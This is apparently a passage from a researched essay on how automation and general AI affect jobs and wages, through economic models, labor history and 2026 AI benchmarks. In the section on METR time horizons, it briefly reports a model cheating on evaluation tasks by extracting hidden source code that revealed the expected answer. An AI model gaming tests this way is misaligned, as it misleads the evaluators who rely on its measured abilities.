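The probabilities describe what machines might be technically able to do. Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs firms would automate, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. They also did not subtract the new jobs that might appear. But they did say that the high-risk jobs could be automated perhaps within a decade or two, so people understandably took the number as a forecast.

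Handel also reads it that way and concludes that actual losses were more than ten times smaller. His conclusion is a reasonable answer to anyone who used the figure to predict mass unemployment, but not to Frey and Osborne.

Frey and Osborne also found that the risk was highest in low-paid jobs that required little schooling. Amodei, by contrast, now expects AI to affect white-collar work first.

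### Tests of the estimate

In a 2016 paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn challenged the method, arguing that people with the same job title do different things. They estimated each worker's risk using a survey that asked individuals about their tasks, and found that only 9 percent of American jobs were above the same threshold of 0.7.

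Bookkeeping clerks show where the difference comes from. Frey and Osborne gave them a 0.98 probability of automation, but only about a quarter of the clerks surveyed said they worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Arntz and her colleagues took such contact as a sign that the job would be hard to automate. This is plausible but not certain, since a shop assistant may talk to customers all day and still lose the job when they start buying online. The gap between 9 and 47 percent therefore mainly shows how much these estimates depend on their assumptions.

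Employment figures are a more direct check on the forecasts of imminent job losses. Handel collected 27 occupations that four influential works on automation used as examples. In ten of them, he thought that any effect of technology would come mainly from new robots and AI. Employment in these ten grew by 13.9 percent between 2008 and 2018, while total employment grew by 6.6 percent. Older computers had already affected the other 17, where employment grew by only 2.7 percent. Employment in all 27 occupations combined grew by 7.5 percent, slightly faster than total employment.

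Setting Handel's figures beside Frey and Osborne's probabilities gives a rough comparison:

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Change in jobs, 2008 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −51% |
| Loan officers | 0.98 | −4% |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | +3% |
| Paralegals | 0.94 | +14% |
| Fast food workers | 0.92 | +30% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | +9% |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | −41% |
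| Journalists | 0.11 | −28% |
| Surgeons | under 0.01 | −30% |

The probabilities would have been a poor guide to which of these jobs were about to shrink. Even the prediction about telemarketers is a doubtful success, because researchers at the Bureau of Labor Statistics attribute most of the job losses to caller ID and to the registries that let people refuse sales calls. The same researchers attribute most of the expected further decline in programmers to offshoring, and Handel doubts that robots had anything to do with the fall in the number of surgeons.

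These are nine occupations out of 702, and the decade began five years before Frey and Osborne published. Most of the machines were also not yet in use. Trucks still needed drivers in 2018, so the growth in trucking jobs cannot show what self-driving trucks would do to those jobs. It does count against people who thought self-driving trucks were about to arrive.

The few machines that had spread are more informative. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002, and vacuuming takes up a good part of a cleaner's day. Yet the number of maids and housekeepers fell by only 0.3 percent between 2008 and 2018. Jobs for tax preparers grew in the 2000s even though tax software was widely available, and declined only later. Handel suggests that automating a task need not remove the job because lower costs can bring in more customers, workers can switch to other tasks, and a growing population buys more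 of most things.

Handel also looked at the occupations that shrank the most, regardless of what the experts had said about them. Between 1999 and 2018, 81 occupations lost more than 45 percent of their jobs, but those 4.4 million jobs were only 3.8 percent of the 1999 total. Many of the biggest losses were among typists, file clerks, sewing machine operators and others whose work had gone to older machines or foreign factories. Handel concludes that technology tends to destroy jobs slowly, and that the effects of personal computers were still unfolding decades after offices bought them. His employment figures end in 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT, so they are evidence about the alarm of the 2010s and not about later systems.

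### Why factory jobs disappeared

The pessimists' forecasts were more accurate for factory work. According to Allen, American manufacturing employment peaked at 20 million in 1979 and then fell by almost nine million. It reached its low point around 2010 and has partly recovered. The country had about 17 million factory jobs when Rifkin was writing and has a little under 13 million now. Factory work did not disappear, but a fall of about a quarter in thirty years changed the lives of millions of people who had expected to earn a good wage without a degree.

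Many Americans blame imports for the loss of factory jobs. Allen calculates that if American factories had made all the manufactured goods the country imported in 2016, they would have employed another 1.4 million people. More elaborate studies put the loss at about 2 million jobs. Exports created roughly as many jobs as imports destroyed. Employment also fell by half to three-quarters in industries that faced little foreign competition, such as paper and primary metals.

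Trade may still have mattered more in the period that tests Rifkin's forecast. Allen mentions a study in which Justin Pierce and Peter Schott attribute the 18 percent fall in factory employment between 2000 and 2007 to the permanent trade status that Congress granted China in 2000. If they are right, imports caused much of the job loss in the years when Rifkin expected machines to cause it.

Allen attributes the fall in factory employment to a change in demand. Americans spent at least half of their consumer budgets on goods until 1970, and they now spend 31 percent. He estimates that if the share had stayed at half, they would buy two-thirds more manufactured goods, and factory employment would hardly have fallen. Automation alone does not explain the fall. Output per worker in manufacturing rose almost fivefold between 1970 and 2016, but productivity had also risen for a century before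 1970, while factory employment grew.

So automation destroyed factory jobs only in combination with slow growth in demand. Once people had a car and a washing machine, more productive factories employed fewer workers rather than making more cars. Nobody can divide the nine million jobs neatly between these causes, because either faster growth in demand or slower growth in productivity would have saved many of the same jobs.

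### Wages and labor's share since 1970

Employment held up, but pay grew more slowly than output. Allen finds that the average real wage in the United States has risen very little since 1973, and that labor's share of national income fell from 56 percent in 1970 to 46 percent in 2016. The real pay of production workers and others without supervisory jobs fell slightly over the period, while the pay of managers and professionals rose sharply. Allen compares these decades to the early industrial revolution. Rifkin's picture of an information elite pulling away from everyone else fits these decades quite well.

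The fall in labor's share is real, but Allen's figures probably exaggerate it. He counts wages and salaries but leaves out the health insurance and pensions that employers pay for. These benefits have become a larger part of labor costs, and the fall is considerably smaller when economists include them.

The finding that wages were flat also depends on which prices are used to adjust them, as in the dispute between Allen and Crafts over British workers. Output per worker in the United States rose by about 70 percent between 1973 and 2016. If labor's share fell from 56 to 46 percent, average pay must have risen by about 40 percent, measured at the prices of what workers produce. Most of the difference between that rise and the flat wage must come from consumer prices rising faster than output prices. The owners of capital can therefore have taken only part of the growth that workers missed.

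Averages hide what happened to people who moved from factories into services. Allen compares full-time workers in 1972 and 2017, after adjusting for inflation:

| Annual earnings | 1972 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Men, semi-skilled factory work | $49,302 | $51,075 |
| Men, low-skilled services | $41,470 | $39,364 |
| Women, semi-skilled factory work | $28,904 | $40,359 |
| Women, low-skilled services | $24,342 | $29,745 |

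Men's pay hardly changed within either factory or service work. But a man in a service job in 2017 earned almost $10,000, or 20 percent, less than a man in a factory job in 1972. By the same comparison, women gained less than $1,000, even though their pay rose in both kinds of work. Allen suggests that equal pay and affirmative action policies may explain why women did better.

Weaker unions are another common explanation. Allen thinks unions probably raised factory wages in 1972, but factory pay did not collapse as unions declined. In 2017 it was still higher than pay in services, for reasons he cannot explain. In his figures, workers lost out mainly because there were fewer factory jobs. His comparison does not test whether stronger unions would have raised pay in services, so the decline of unions could still have mattered.

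Wages in Britain followed a different course despite the same technology, so knowing only that computers were coming was not enough to predict wages in both countries. Manufacturing's share of British employment fell from 34 percent in 1971 to 9 percent in 2011, but the average real wage rose by 80 percent. Much of that increase came from people moving into better jobs. Production and other non-supervisory workers gained only 14 percent, while managers and professionals gained 93 percent and became a much larger part of the workforce. Labor's share of national income also fell, from about 65 percent in the early 1970s to half in 1996, and then recovered to about 55 percent.

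### The missing middle and the missing men

Economists first explained growing inequality by saying that computers raised the demand for educated workers. As Handel recounts, this theory had difficulty explaining why the gap between the middle and the bottom of the pay scale stopped widening in the late 1990s. Economists then noticed that much of the work in the middle, such as bookkeeping or running a machine, followed rules that a programmer could write down, while cleaning a room or caring for a patient did not. They concluded that computers would produce job polarization, the growth of high-paid and low-paid jobs and the decline of those in between.

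The MIT economist David Autor reports in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60 percent of American employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012. Automation best explains the decline in typing and filing, which did not move abroad on a large scale. It only partly explains the decline in production work, where trade and the shift in spending also reduced employment.

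Some of the men who lost such work left the labor force. The share of men aged 25 to 54 who had a job or were looking for one fell from about 96 percent in 1970 to 92 percent in 1995 and 89 percent in 2024. The unemployment rate excludes these men, a flaw the 1964 committee had complained about. More women took paid work over the same period, which is why the overall employment ratio could recover.

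In *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio* (2020), Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney reviewed possible causes of the fall in employment between 1999 and 2018. Apart from the aging of the population, they judged that imports from China and the spread of industrial robots mattered most. They attributed less of the fall to disability insurance, and less still to higher minimum wages and the growing number of men with prison records. Two-thirds of the fall in men's labor force participation since 1970 had already happened when Rifkin published his book. Men's participation reached its low point around 2014 and has since risen by about a percentage point, although American factories have kept installing robots.

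## Why human work survived, and whether it would survive general AI

American factories have lost about a quarter of their jobs since Rifkin wrote *The End of Work*, yet people aged 25 to 54 are slightly more likely to have a job now than they were then. Economists explain this by compensation, in which new jobs elsewhere offset the ones lost. Anyone who expects the same with AI has to show that the conditions for compensation would still hold.

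An employer may give a task to a person because no machine can do it, or because machine time is expensive and has better uses, which makes the person cheaper. General AI would nearly eliminate the tasks that no machine can do, but that alone would not make machine time cheap. Some forms of compensation for lost jobs depend on tasks that machines can't do, while others only require people to have a comparative advantage in something.

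### Four forms of compensation

Machines can create work in the trade they enter by making its product cheaper. Suppose a new loom halves the labor in a yard of cloth and competition halves the price. If customers then buy twice as much cloth, the industry needs as many weavers as before, and if they buy three times as much, it needs 50 percent more. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) cites the economist James Bessen's finding that early textiles, steel and cars followed this pattern, with employment rising for decades and then falling once demand was close to its limit. But this only works if machines can't do the whole job. If looms ran without weavers, selling more cloth wouldn't create any work for weavers.

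The money that buyers save can also create work elsewhere. A family that spends less on clothes may eat out more often, so a restaurant hires another waiter. Much of the American shift in spending from goods to services has happened this way, and Albrecht shows that more of each dollar spent on services goes to workers' pay. The restaurant might hire a waiter even if a robot would do the job better, as long as the robot's owner can earn more by using it for something else. People only need to be at less of a disadvantage to robots in waiting tables than in other work, though this doesn't determine how much the waiter earns.

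New tasks are another source of work. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect, and the creation of new tasks for people the reinstatement effect. Autor and Thompson point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that American statistical agencies had no category for web designers before 1990 or for data scientists before 2018. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, people get the new tasks because they have a relative advantage in them, so here too people can be worse than machines at a task and still get it, if their disadvantage is smaller there than in other tasks.

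Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that new jobs contain anything new at the most basic level. A prompt engineer decides what result he wants from an AI system, writes instructions for it, reads and judges the output, and chooses whether to try again. People could do all of that long before the job existed. If machines could do it too, they could take over the job as soon as it appeared.

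Finally, a task that is hard to automate can become the bottleneck in a larger process. Suppose that every patient at a clinic needs a diagnosis and an injection, and that a doctor and a nurse can each deal with 20 patients a day. If software then diagnoses 200 a day, the clinic needs ten nurses to keep up, and nurses can ask for more money. Bottlenecks can raise wages more than the other forms of compensation can, but only if there is work that machines cannot do. If a robot could give injections for $5 each, no nurse could charge much more than that, however many patients were waiting.

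### When the surviving work pays less

Forty years ago, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both seemed likely to lose their jobs to computers. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen 39 percent and their employment has fallen 32 percent, while inventory clerks' wages have fallen 13 percent and their employment has grown 175 percent.

Autor and Thompson explain the difference by which tasks computers took over. Accounting software did the filing and simple arithmetic, which left clerks with the harder work of reconciling accounts and solving problems. Fewer people qualified for the job, and those who did could earn more. Scanners and stock systems did the tracking and pricing, the hardest parts of an inventory clerk's job, and left the counting and shelving. Many more people could do that work, and competition among them held wages down.

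To test this more widely, Autor and Thompson studied 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise in each task by how specialized the vocabulary in its description was. When an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent. Other things also changed in those years. Online shopping, for example, must account for many of the new warehouse jobs, so the growth in inventory clerks can't be attributed to changes in expertise alone. But the pattern across occupations is a good reason not to infer pay from the number of jobs.

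In both examples, people kept part of the job. AI that did both the hard and the easy parts would leave them none of it, and Autor and Thompson treat that as a separate scenario, in which labor is no longer scarce. They are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs much like today's, and less sure about 2040 and 2050. They also mention chess and Go, where teams of people and computers briefly beat either alone, until people no longer improved the computers' play. AI could therefore make workers more productive at first and still replace them later.

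### What happened to the horse

In his chapter of *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), Leontief predicted that the role of people as the most important factor of production would shrink, just as the role of farm horses had shrunk until tractors replaced them all. He had already used the comparison in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) to make the same point as the 1966 fable about a commission of horses, that output per worker can rise even as machines make the workers unnecessary.

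Horses had kept their work through several earlier machines because, as with people, new demand made up for the work they lost. A horse towing a canal boat could move about 50 times as much as a horse pulling a cart, but cheap transport increased trade, so demand for horses held up. Railways then destroyed the long-distance coach business. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the station. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, so a prediction in 1830 that horses would lose their work would have looked wrong for the rest of the century.

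The internal combustion engine then arrived, and the number of horses in the United States fell by about 85 percent between 1910 and 1960. Albrecht gives a peak of 27.3 million in 1920 and roughly 3 million farm horses and mules in 1960. That is a slightly steeper fall, though the two figures may not count the same animals.

One reply to the comparison between workers and horses is that horses were too specialized. Horton, in *AI, Labor, and the Parable of the Horse*, observes that a horse could only push and pull, whereas a truck driver may take inventory, make sales and do simple repairs as well as drive. A driver who lost his job could therefore find several others that pay about as well. Horton thinks an accountant is more like the horse, because few well-paid jobs are open to him without long retraining. This is a good answer to fears that self-driving trucks will harm low-paid workers,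 but a much weaker one to fears about general AI, because versatility protects workers only if machines cannot also do the other jobs they could move to.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that engines were perfect substitutes for horses, but that AI is not a perfect substitute for people. Economists call two things perfect substitutes if one replaces the other at the same rate in every task. An AI system that did the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists would be an imperfect substitute, even though it was better than a person at both jobs. In that case, more AI makes people more productive, because each person who takes on a task frees some AI for what it does best. Tabarrok admits that wages could still fall if the goods people make lose value faster than people's output grows. He expects new technology and capital to prevent this, since farmers, unlike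 horses, could learn to drive tractors. He also expects the people who own AI to spend much of their new income on services provided by people.

The history of the tractor weakens the contrast. Early tractors could plow but could not weed between rows of growing crops, so for years they were very imperfect substitutes for horses. Manufacturers solved that problem in the 1920s and kept improving their machines. In 1940, most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. The tractor's uneven abilities kept horses working for several more decades, but tractors eventually replaced them.

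Tabarrok's argument about productivity is also about having more AI with the same abilities. If AI learns to do more kinds of task, people lose some of the work in which their labor was scarce, and the effect on wages can reverse.

Albrecht answers Leontief that demand for human labor could fall to zero only if no spending anywhere paid for human work, including that of truckers, designers and cleaners. He rightly finds this hard to imagine, but demand for horses collapsed without reaching zero. About 3 million horses were left in 1960, and some still race and give rides to children. A loss of 85 percent of human jobs would be a catastrophe, even though it would leave demand for labor well above zero.

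### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

Economists often answer the horse analogy with the law of comparative advantage, which goes back to Ricardo's work on trade. It implies that people will have something useful to do even if machines are better at everything.

Suppose a hospital's machine can write 100 reports or look after ten patients in a day, while a person can write one report or look after two patients. For each patient looked after, the machine writes ten fewer reports, but the person writes only half a report fewer. The hospital therefore does best to have the person look after patients, which saves a fifth of the machine's day. If a day of machine time rents for $1,000, the hospital would pay up to $200 for a day of the person's work.

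If machine time falls to $50 a day, the person's work is worth at most $10 a day. The person's comparative advantage has not changed, because the machine still gives up ten reports to look after a patient and the person gives up half of one. The law of comparative advantage guarantees that the person's work has some value, but the price of machine time determines how much, and $10 a day may not pay for food and rent. If supervision, insurance and a place to work cost the hospital more than $10 a day, it will not hire the person at any wage. Similarly, a horse was still relatively good at some jobs in 1950, but its work had to be worth at least as much as its upkeep.

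Tabarrok reports that two of his critics, Matthew Barnett and Zvi Mowshowitz, accept that human labor would still be worth something after general AI, but think it could be worth less than the cost of living.

AI might also lower the cost of living. If food and housing prices fell as fast as wages, $10 could buy as much as $200 does now. The price of hay in the United States halved between 1910 and 1930 as tractors spread, and cheaper hay delayed the horse's decline but did not stop it. Much of the cost of housing is land, which AI cannot make and which the owners of machines may also want.

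### A toy model with robots that work alone

An economist who posts on the forum LessWrong as tim h has proposed a simple model of how fast human productivity would have to grow to keep wages level. In the model, people and robots make the same product separately. L workers using K units of equipment make H × L^(2/3) × K^(1/3) units of it, where H measures human productivity. The exponent on capital is one-third, which is a standard assumption. M units of robots make R × M units with no human help. Total output is therefore

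Y = H × L^(2/3) × K^(1/3) + R × M.

Owners can put their capital into equipment for workers or into robots, and they will move it until both earn the same return. One more unit of robots adds R to output. One more unit of equipment adds (1/3) × H × (L/K)^(2/3). Setting the two equal gives the amount of equipment per worker:

K/L = (H/3R)^(3/2).

The wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is

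w = (2/3) × H × (K/L)^(1/3) = (2/3) × H × (H/3R)^(1/2).

So the wage is proportional to H^(3/2) divided by R^(1/2). It grows at one and a half times the growth rate of human productivity, minus half the growth rate of robot productivity. The wage stays level when human productivity grows a third as fast as robot productivity. If robots improve by 10 percent a year, people have to improve by about 3.3 percent a year to keep the wage level.

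| Growth of human productivity, with robots at 10% | Growth of the wage |
|---|---|
| 0% | −5% a year |
| 1.5% | −2.75% a year |
| 3.3% | 0% |
| 5% | +2.5% a year |

In this model, robots lower wages by drawing capital away from workers. If robots become twice as productive and people's productivity stays the same, equipment per worker falls by 65 percent and wages fall by 29 percent. In Allen's account of the 19th century, British wages recovered because the country accumulated enough capital for its workers. In this model, more saving would not reverse the fall in wages, because once owners are building robots, every extra unit of capital goes into more robots.

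The result assumes that customers do not care whether a person or a robot made the product, that robots need no human help, and that capital moves freely between the two uses. It also assumes that land and energy are never scarce, that the number of workers is fixed, and that owners find it worthwhile to use both methods. The model does not specify what drives human productivity. Tabarrok hopes that AI will produce inventions that make people more productive too, in which case 3.3 percent might be achievable. That would be unusually fast, though. Gordon's historical maximum of about 2.5 percent a year is for output per person, and part of that growth came from giving people more equipment.

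### When wages collapse before full automation

In Korinek and Suh's model, machines take over work gradually. The model divides all work into tiny tasks, such as recalling a fact or reading a facial expression, and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computers improve, machines can do tasks higher up the ranking. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one adds little to output unless the others keep up. Human work therefore remains a bottleneck as long as there are some tasks that only people can do.

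Automation pushes wages up by putting plentiful capital to work on more tasks, which raises output and the value of the work people still do. It also pushes wages down by crowding displaced workers into the remaining tasks, where they compete with one another. Wages rise at first because the gain in output has the larger effect, then fall once the effect of crowding outweighs it.

Labor stops being scarce once the share of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labor. With ten units of capital for each unit of labor, that share is 91 percent. Beyond this threshold, a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns, even though machines still cannot do every task. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks and then drop by about 85 percent.

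More capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on a race between automation and saving. Korinek's summary of the work, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), warns that wages can fall if automation is too fast, even if it is never complete. He and Suh simulated four cases:

| What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| The share of tasks only people can do shrinks by 1% a year and never reaches zero | They rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
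| All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Many tasks within a few years, but some remain out of reach | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The outcome depends mainly on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. If they do, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse no matter how much people save. If there is always a harder task, wages can rise forever, as long as the stock of such tasks shrinks slowly enough for capital to keep up. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, that stock can shrink by at most 18 percent a year. Human brains have finite computing power, which is evidence for a maximum.

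After the collapse, the simulated economy grows by 18 percent a year while wages stay flat, so labor's share of income falls toward zero. The simulations' starting values imply that the wage settles nearly two-thirds below its initial level. That figure is only an illustration, because it depends on the assumption that one worker does exactly as much as one unit of capital in any task a machine can do.

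Korinek and Suh also show that the result changes easily. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall to the return on capital even if there is always a harder task for people to do. If AI speeds up research, technical progress raises the returns on both capital and labor, and wages grow again after the collapse. They think both forces would probably operate, but they do not combine them in one model.

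### When wages level off

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a less alarming result about wages. Restrepo, who co-authored the theory of displacement and reinstatement, discloses that he sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. He assumes that computers will be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power will grow without limit.

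Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Food and energy production are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. In his model, computers end up doing all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. If a fixed number of people did all the work in one bottleneck, the economy would produce more and more of everything else but could not use it. Comparative advantage does not keep computers out of bottleneck work. In Ricardo's theory, a very large country that trades with a small one can still make both goods, and computers are in the large country's position.

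A worker's wage then cannot exceed the price of the computing power that would replace him. This also holds for supplementary work that people still do, since a higher wage would make it worth automating. Wages do not fall to zero, because computing power keeps a positive price. But they stop growing with the economy while income from computers continues to grow, so labor's share of income approaches zero.

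Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before general AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn their old wages. The proof requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. If the workers also need land or energy, they have to bid against the AI economy for it, and their old wages are no longer guaranteed. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of such inputs, and shows that wages and land rents together would still rise, though workers who own no land could end up worse off.

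Restrepo's model and Korinek and Suh's agree more than their seemingly contradictory results suggest. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage after full automation equals what a person could produce with no capital. Restrepo's starting economy has no computers or other capital, so his workers could leave with everything they need to keep producing. Workers today use trucks, hospitals and power lines that mostly belong to someone else. If the owners would rather use that capital to run machines, wages can fall far below today's level before Restrepo's guarantee applies.

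The path of automation also matters to individual workers. In Restrepo's model, if computing power is the limiting factor, automation is gradual and total wages rise throughout. If algorithms are the limiting factor and computing power is plentiful, each breakthrough can cut the pay of a whole group of workers at once, and total wages can fall for a time.

### Cost, scale and the demand for people

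General AI would cap wages at the cost of having machines do the same work. If the supply of machines also keeps growing, labor's share of income falls toward zero, as it does in both models of full automation. But the cap could be higher than what people earn now. If replacing a plumber cost $400 a day in computing power and robot rental, plumbers could still earn up to $400 a day. The forecast that wages will collapse therefore assumes that machines will be cheap as well as general.

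Whether human work would survive general AI also depends on how much computing power is available. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. At those rates, the computers could match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, while several billion people have jobs. The estimate of computing capacity dates from 2023, capacity has grown since, and a machine may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job. Still, the first general AI could be too scarce to replace most workers. Its owners would use it where it earned the most, and other people would keep their jobs until there was more of it.

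Demand for human service could keep some wages high even if machines were cheap and plentiful. Albrecht cites research attributing more than three-quarters of the long shift toward services to rising incomes rather than changes in price. If richer people want more personal attention, AI that makes everyone richer could raise demand for it. He also cites experiments in which making an artwork exclusive raised its value by 44 percent if a person had made it and by 21 percent if AI had. But people's willingness to pay for art is weak evidence of how much they would spend on elder care or teaching. Most services also grew when machines could not provide them, so the past shift cannot show how many customers wanted a person and how many had no alternative.

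Restrepo doubts that the preference for human service would survive if AI service were much better. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, knows its patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human. The economist Philip Trammell, whose essay Albrecht discusses, expects the range of AI-made goods to keep growing and to draw spending away from human services. Original Coca-Cola similarly fell from half of the American soda market to less than 20 percent as new drinks appeared, even though many people still liked it.

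Albrecht replies by calculating what would happen if 85 percent of spending went to things that involve no human labor, and labor made up 30 percent of the cost of the rest. Labor's share would then be 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percent. It is now roughly 60 percent, so output would have to grow more than thirteenfold to keep total wages where they are. That would take about 16 years at the 18 percent growth in Korinek and Suh's simulations, and about 130 years at 2 percent. The calculation depends on 15 percent of spending staying with human services, which Trammell disputes.

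Governments could also reserve some jobs for people by law. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers, and find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. In their simulation, a government that slows automation to raise wages gives up little output at first, but eventually loses almost all of what full automation would have produced. Because that loss is so large, the government could in principle make workers better off by instead allowing full automation and taxing the owners of the machines.

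## How general AI is in 2026, and what it has done to jobs

In Korinek and Suh's example, wages drop steeply once machines can do more than about 80 percent of tasks. AI in 2026 is probably well short of that. *‘Humans could go the way of horses’* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong of Goldman Sachs estimated in January that AI could automate 25 percent of all work hours. Like Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, their figure is a judgment about what machines could do, based on government data about jobs.

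A system can handle long tasks and still fail at physical work or newly created tasks, or need constant checking, so it helps to look at each part of generality separately.

### Tests built from paid work

AI does best on GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations that contribute heavily to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote and graded the tasks, which take a person about seven hours on average. GPT-5.4 was released in March 2026, and on a subset of 220 tasks, judges rated its work as good as a human's or better 83 percent of the time, Tawil reports. OpenAI has since made a second version of the test with longer assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 6.2 points higher on that version than its predecessor, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).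 OpenAI designs this test and sells the models, so independent tests matter more.

AI still fails most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and the company Scale AI built from real freelance jobs. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best system met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out. Less than a year later, Anthropic's model Fable 5 met it on 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

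Much of the difference between 83 and 15.8 percent probably comes from the kind of work. Many of the freelance projects require design software, which AI agents still operate badly. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. Automated judges often miss such faults. The center's automated judge passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9 percent of projects, while human judges passed it on 6.3 percent. Newer models are better at using software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

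The index also allows a rough cost comparison. The average project was worth about $580, and the center let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. If it had spent the full amount on all 240 projects, the total would have been $36,000 for 38 acceptable ones, or almost $950 each, not counting the cost of checking the work. At that success rate, hiring the professionals would be cheaper. With the same budget, the AI would become cheaper at a success rate of about 26 percent, again ignoring the cost of checking. A client who knew in advance which projects the AI would do well could already save money by giving it only those.

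The research organization Epoch AI tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Those two models lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, so a high score on such an index does not mean a model can do a particular job.

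### Length and reliability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task AI agents can complete. It times skilled professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. Task length here is the time a skilled professional needs, and agents usually finish much faster.

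The time horizons of the best models have doubled about every four months, and the longest are now too long for METR's tests to measure reliably. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

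Even a reliable eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do all jobs. METR says that its human testers know as little about a project as a new hire would, so an experienced employee might finish the same work much sooner. Its tasks also have clear instructions and are scored automatically, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade.

Another reason for caution is that models did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that had taken professionals longer. Current models can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A time horizon measured on software is therefore a poor guide to how long a task AI can manage in other fields.

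OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well agents do the work of the company's own researchers. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring the training of a model, but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

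Most employers would want a success rate well above half. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80 percent success. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, even though Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. His comparison gives good reason not to treat METR's horizons as a measure of what AI can do at work. It is weaker evidence that progress is slow, since agents' success rate on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

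Employers also care whether AI gives the right answer every time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of questions about spreadsheets and business reports correctly on all five attempts. If the questions were equally hard, the model would have been right on about 91 percent of attempts. An analyst who got one answer in eleven wrong would need someone to check every answer.

Tasks are not equally hard for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer that can learn which tasks a model always succeeds on can automate those without waiting for a model that is reliable at everything.

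### Physical work and new tasks

All these tests are done on a computer, so a model could pass every one and still be unable to change a hospital bed. Tawil lists the difficulty of putting AI into robots as one of the obstacles to full automation.

It is also hard to test whether AI could do jobs that do not exist yet. One substitute is to give it unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3, for example, puts a model in game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. OpenAI says its own model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9 percent.

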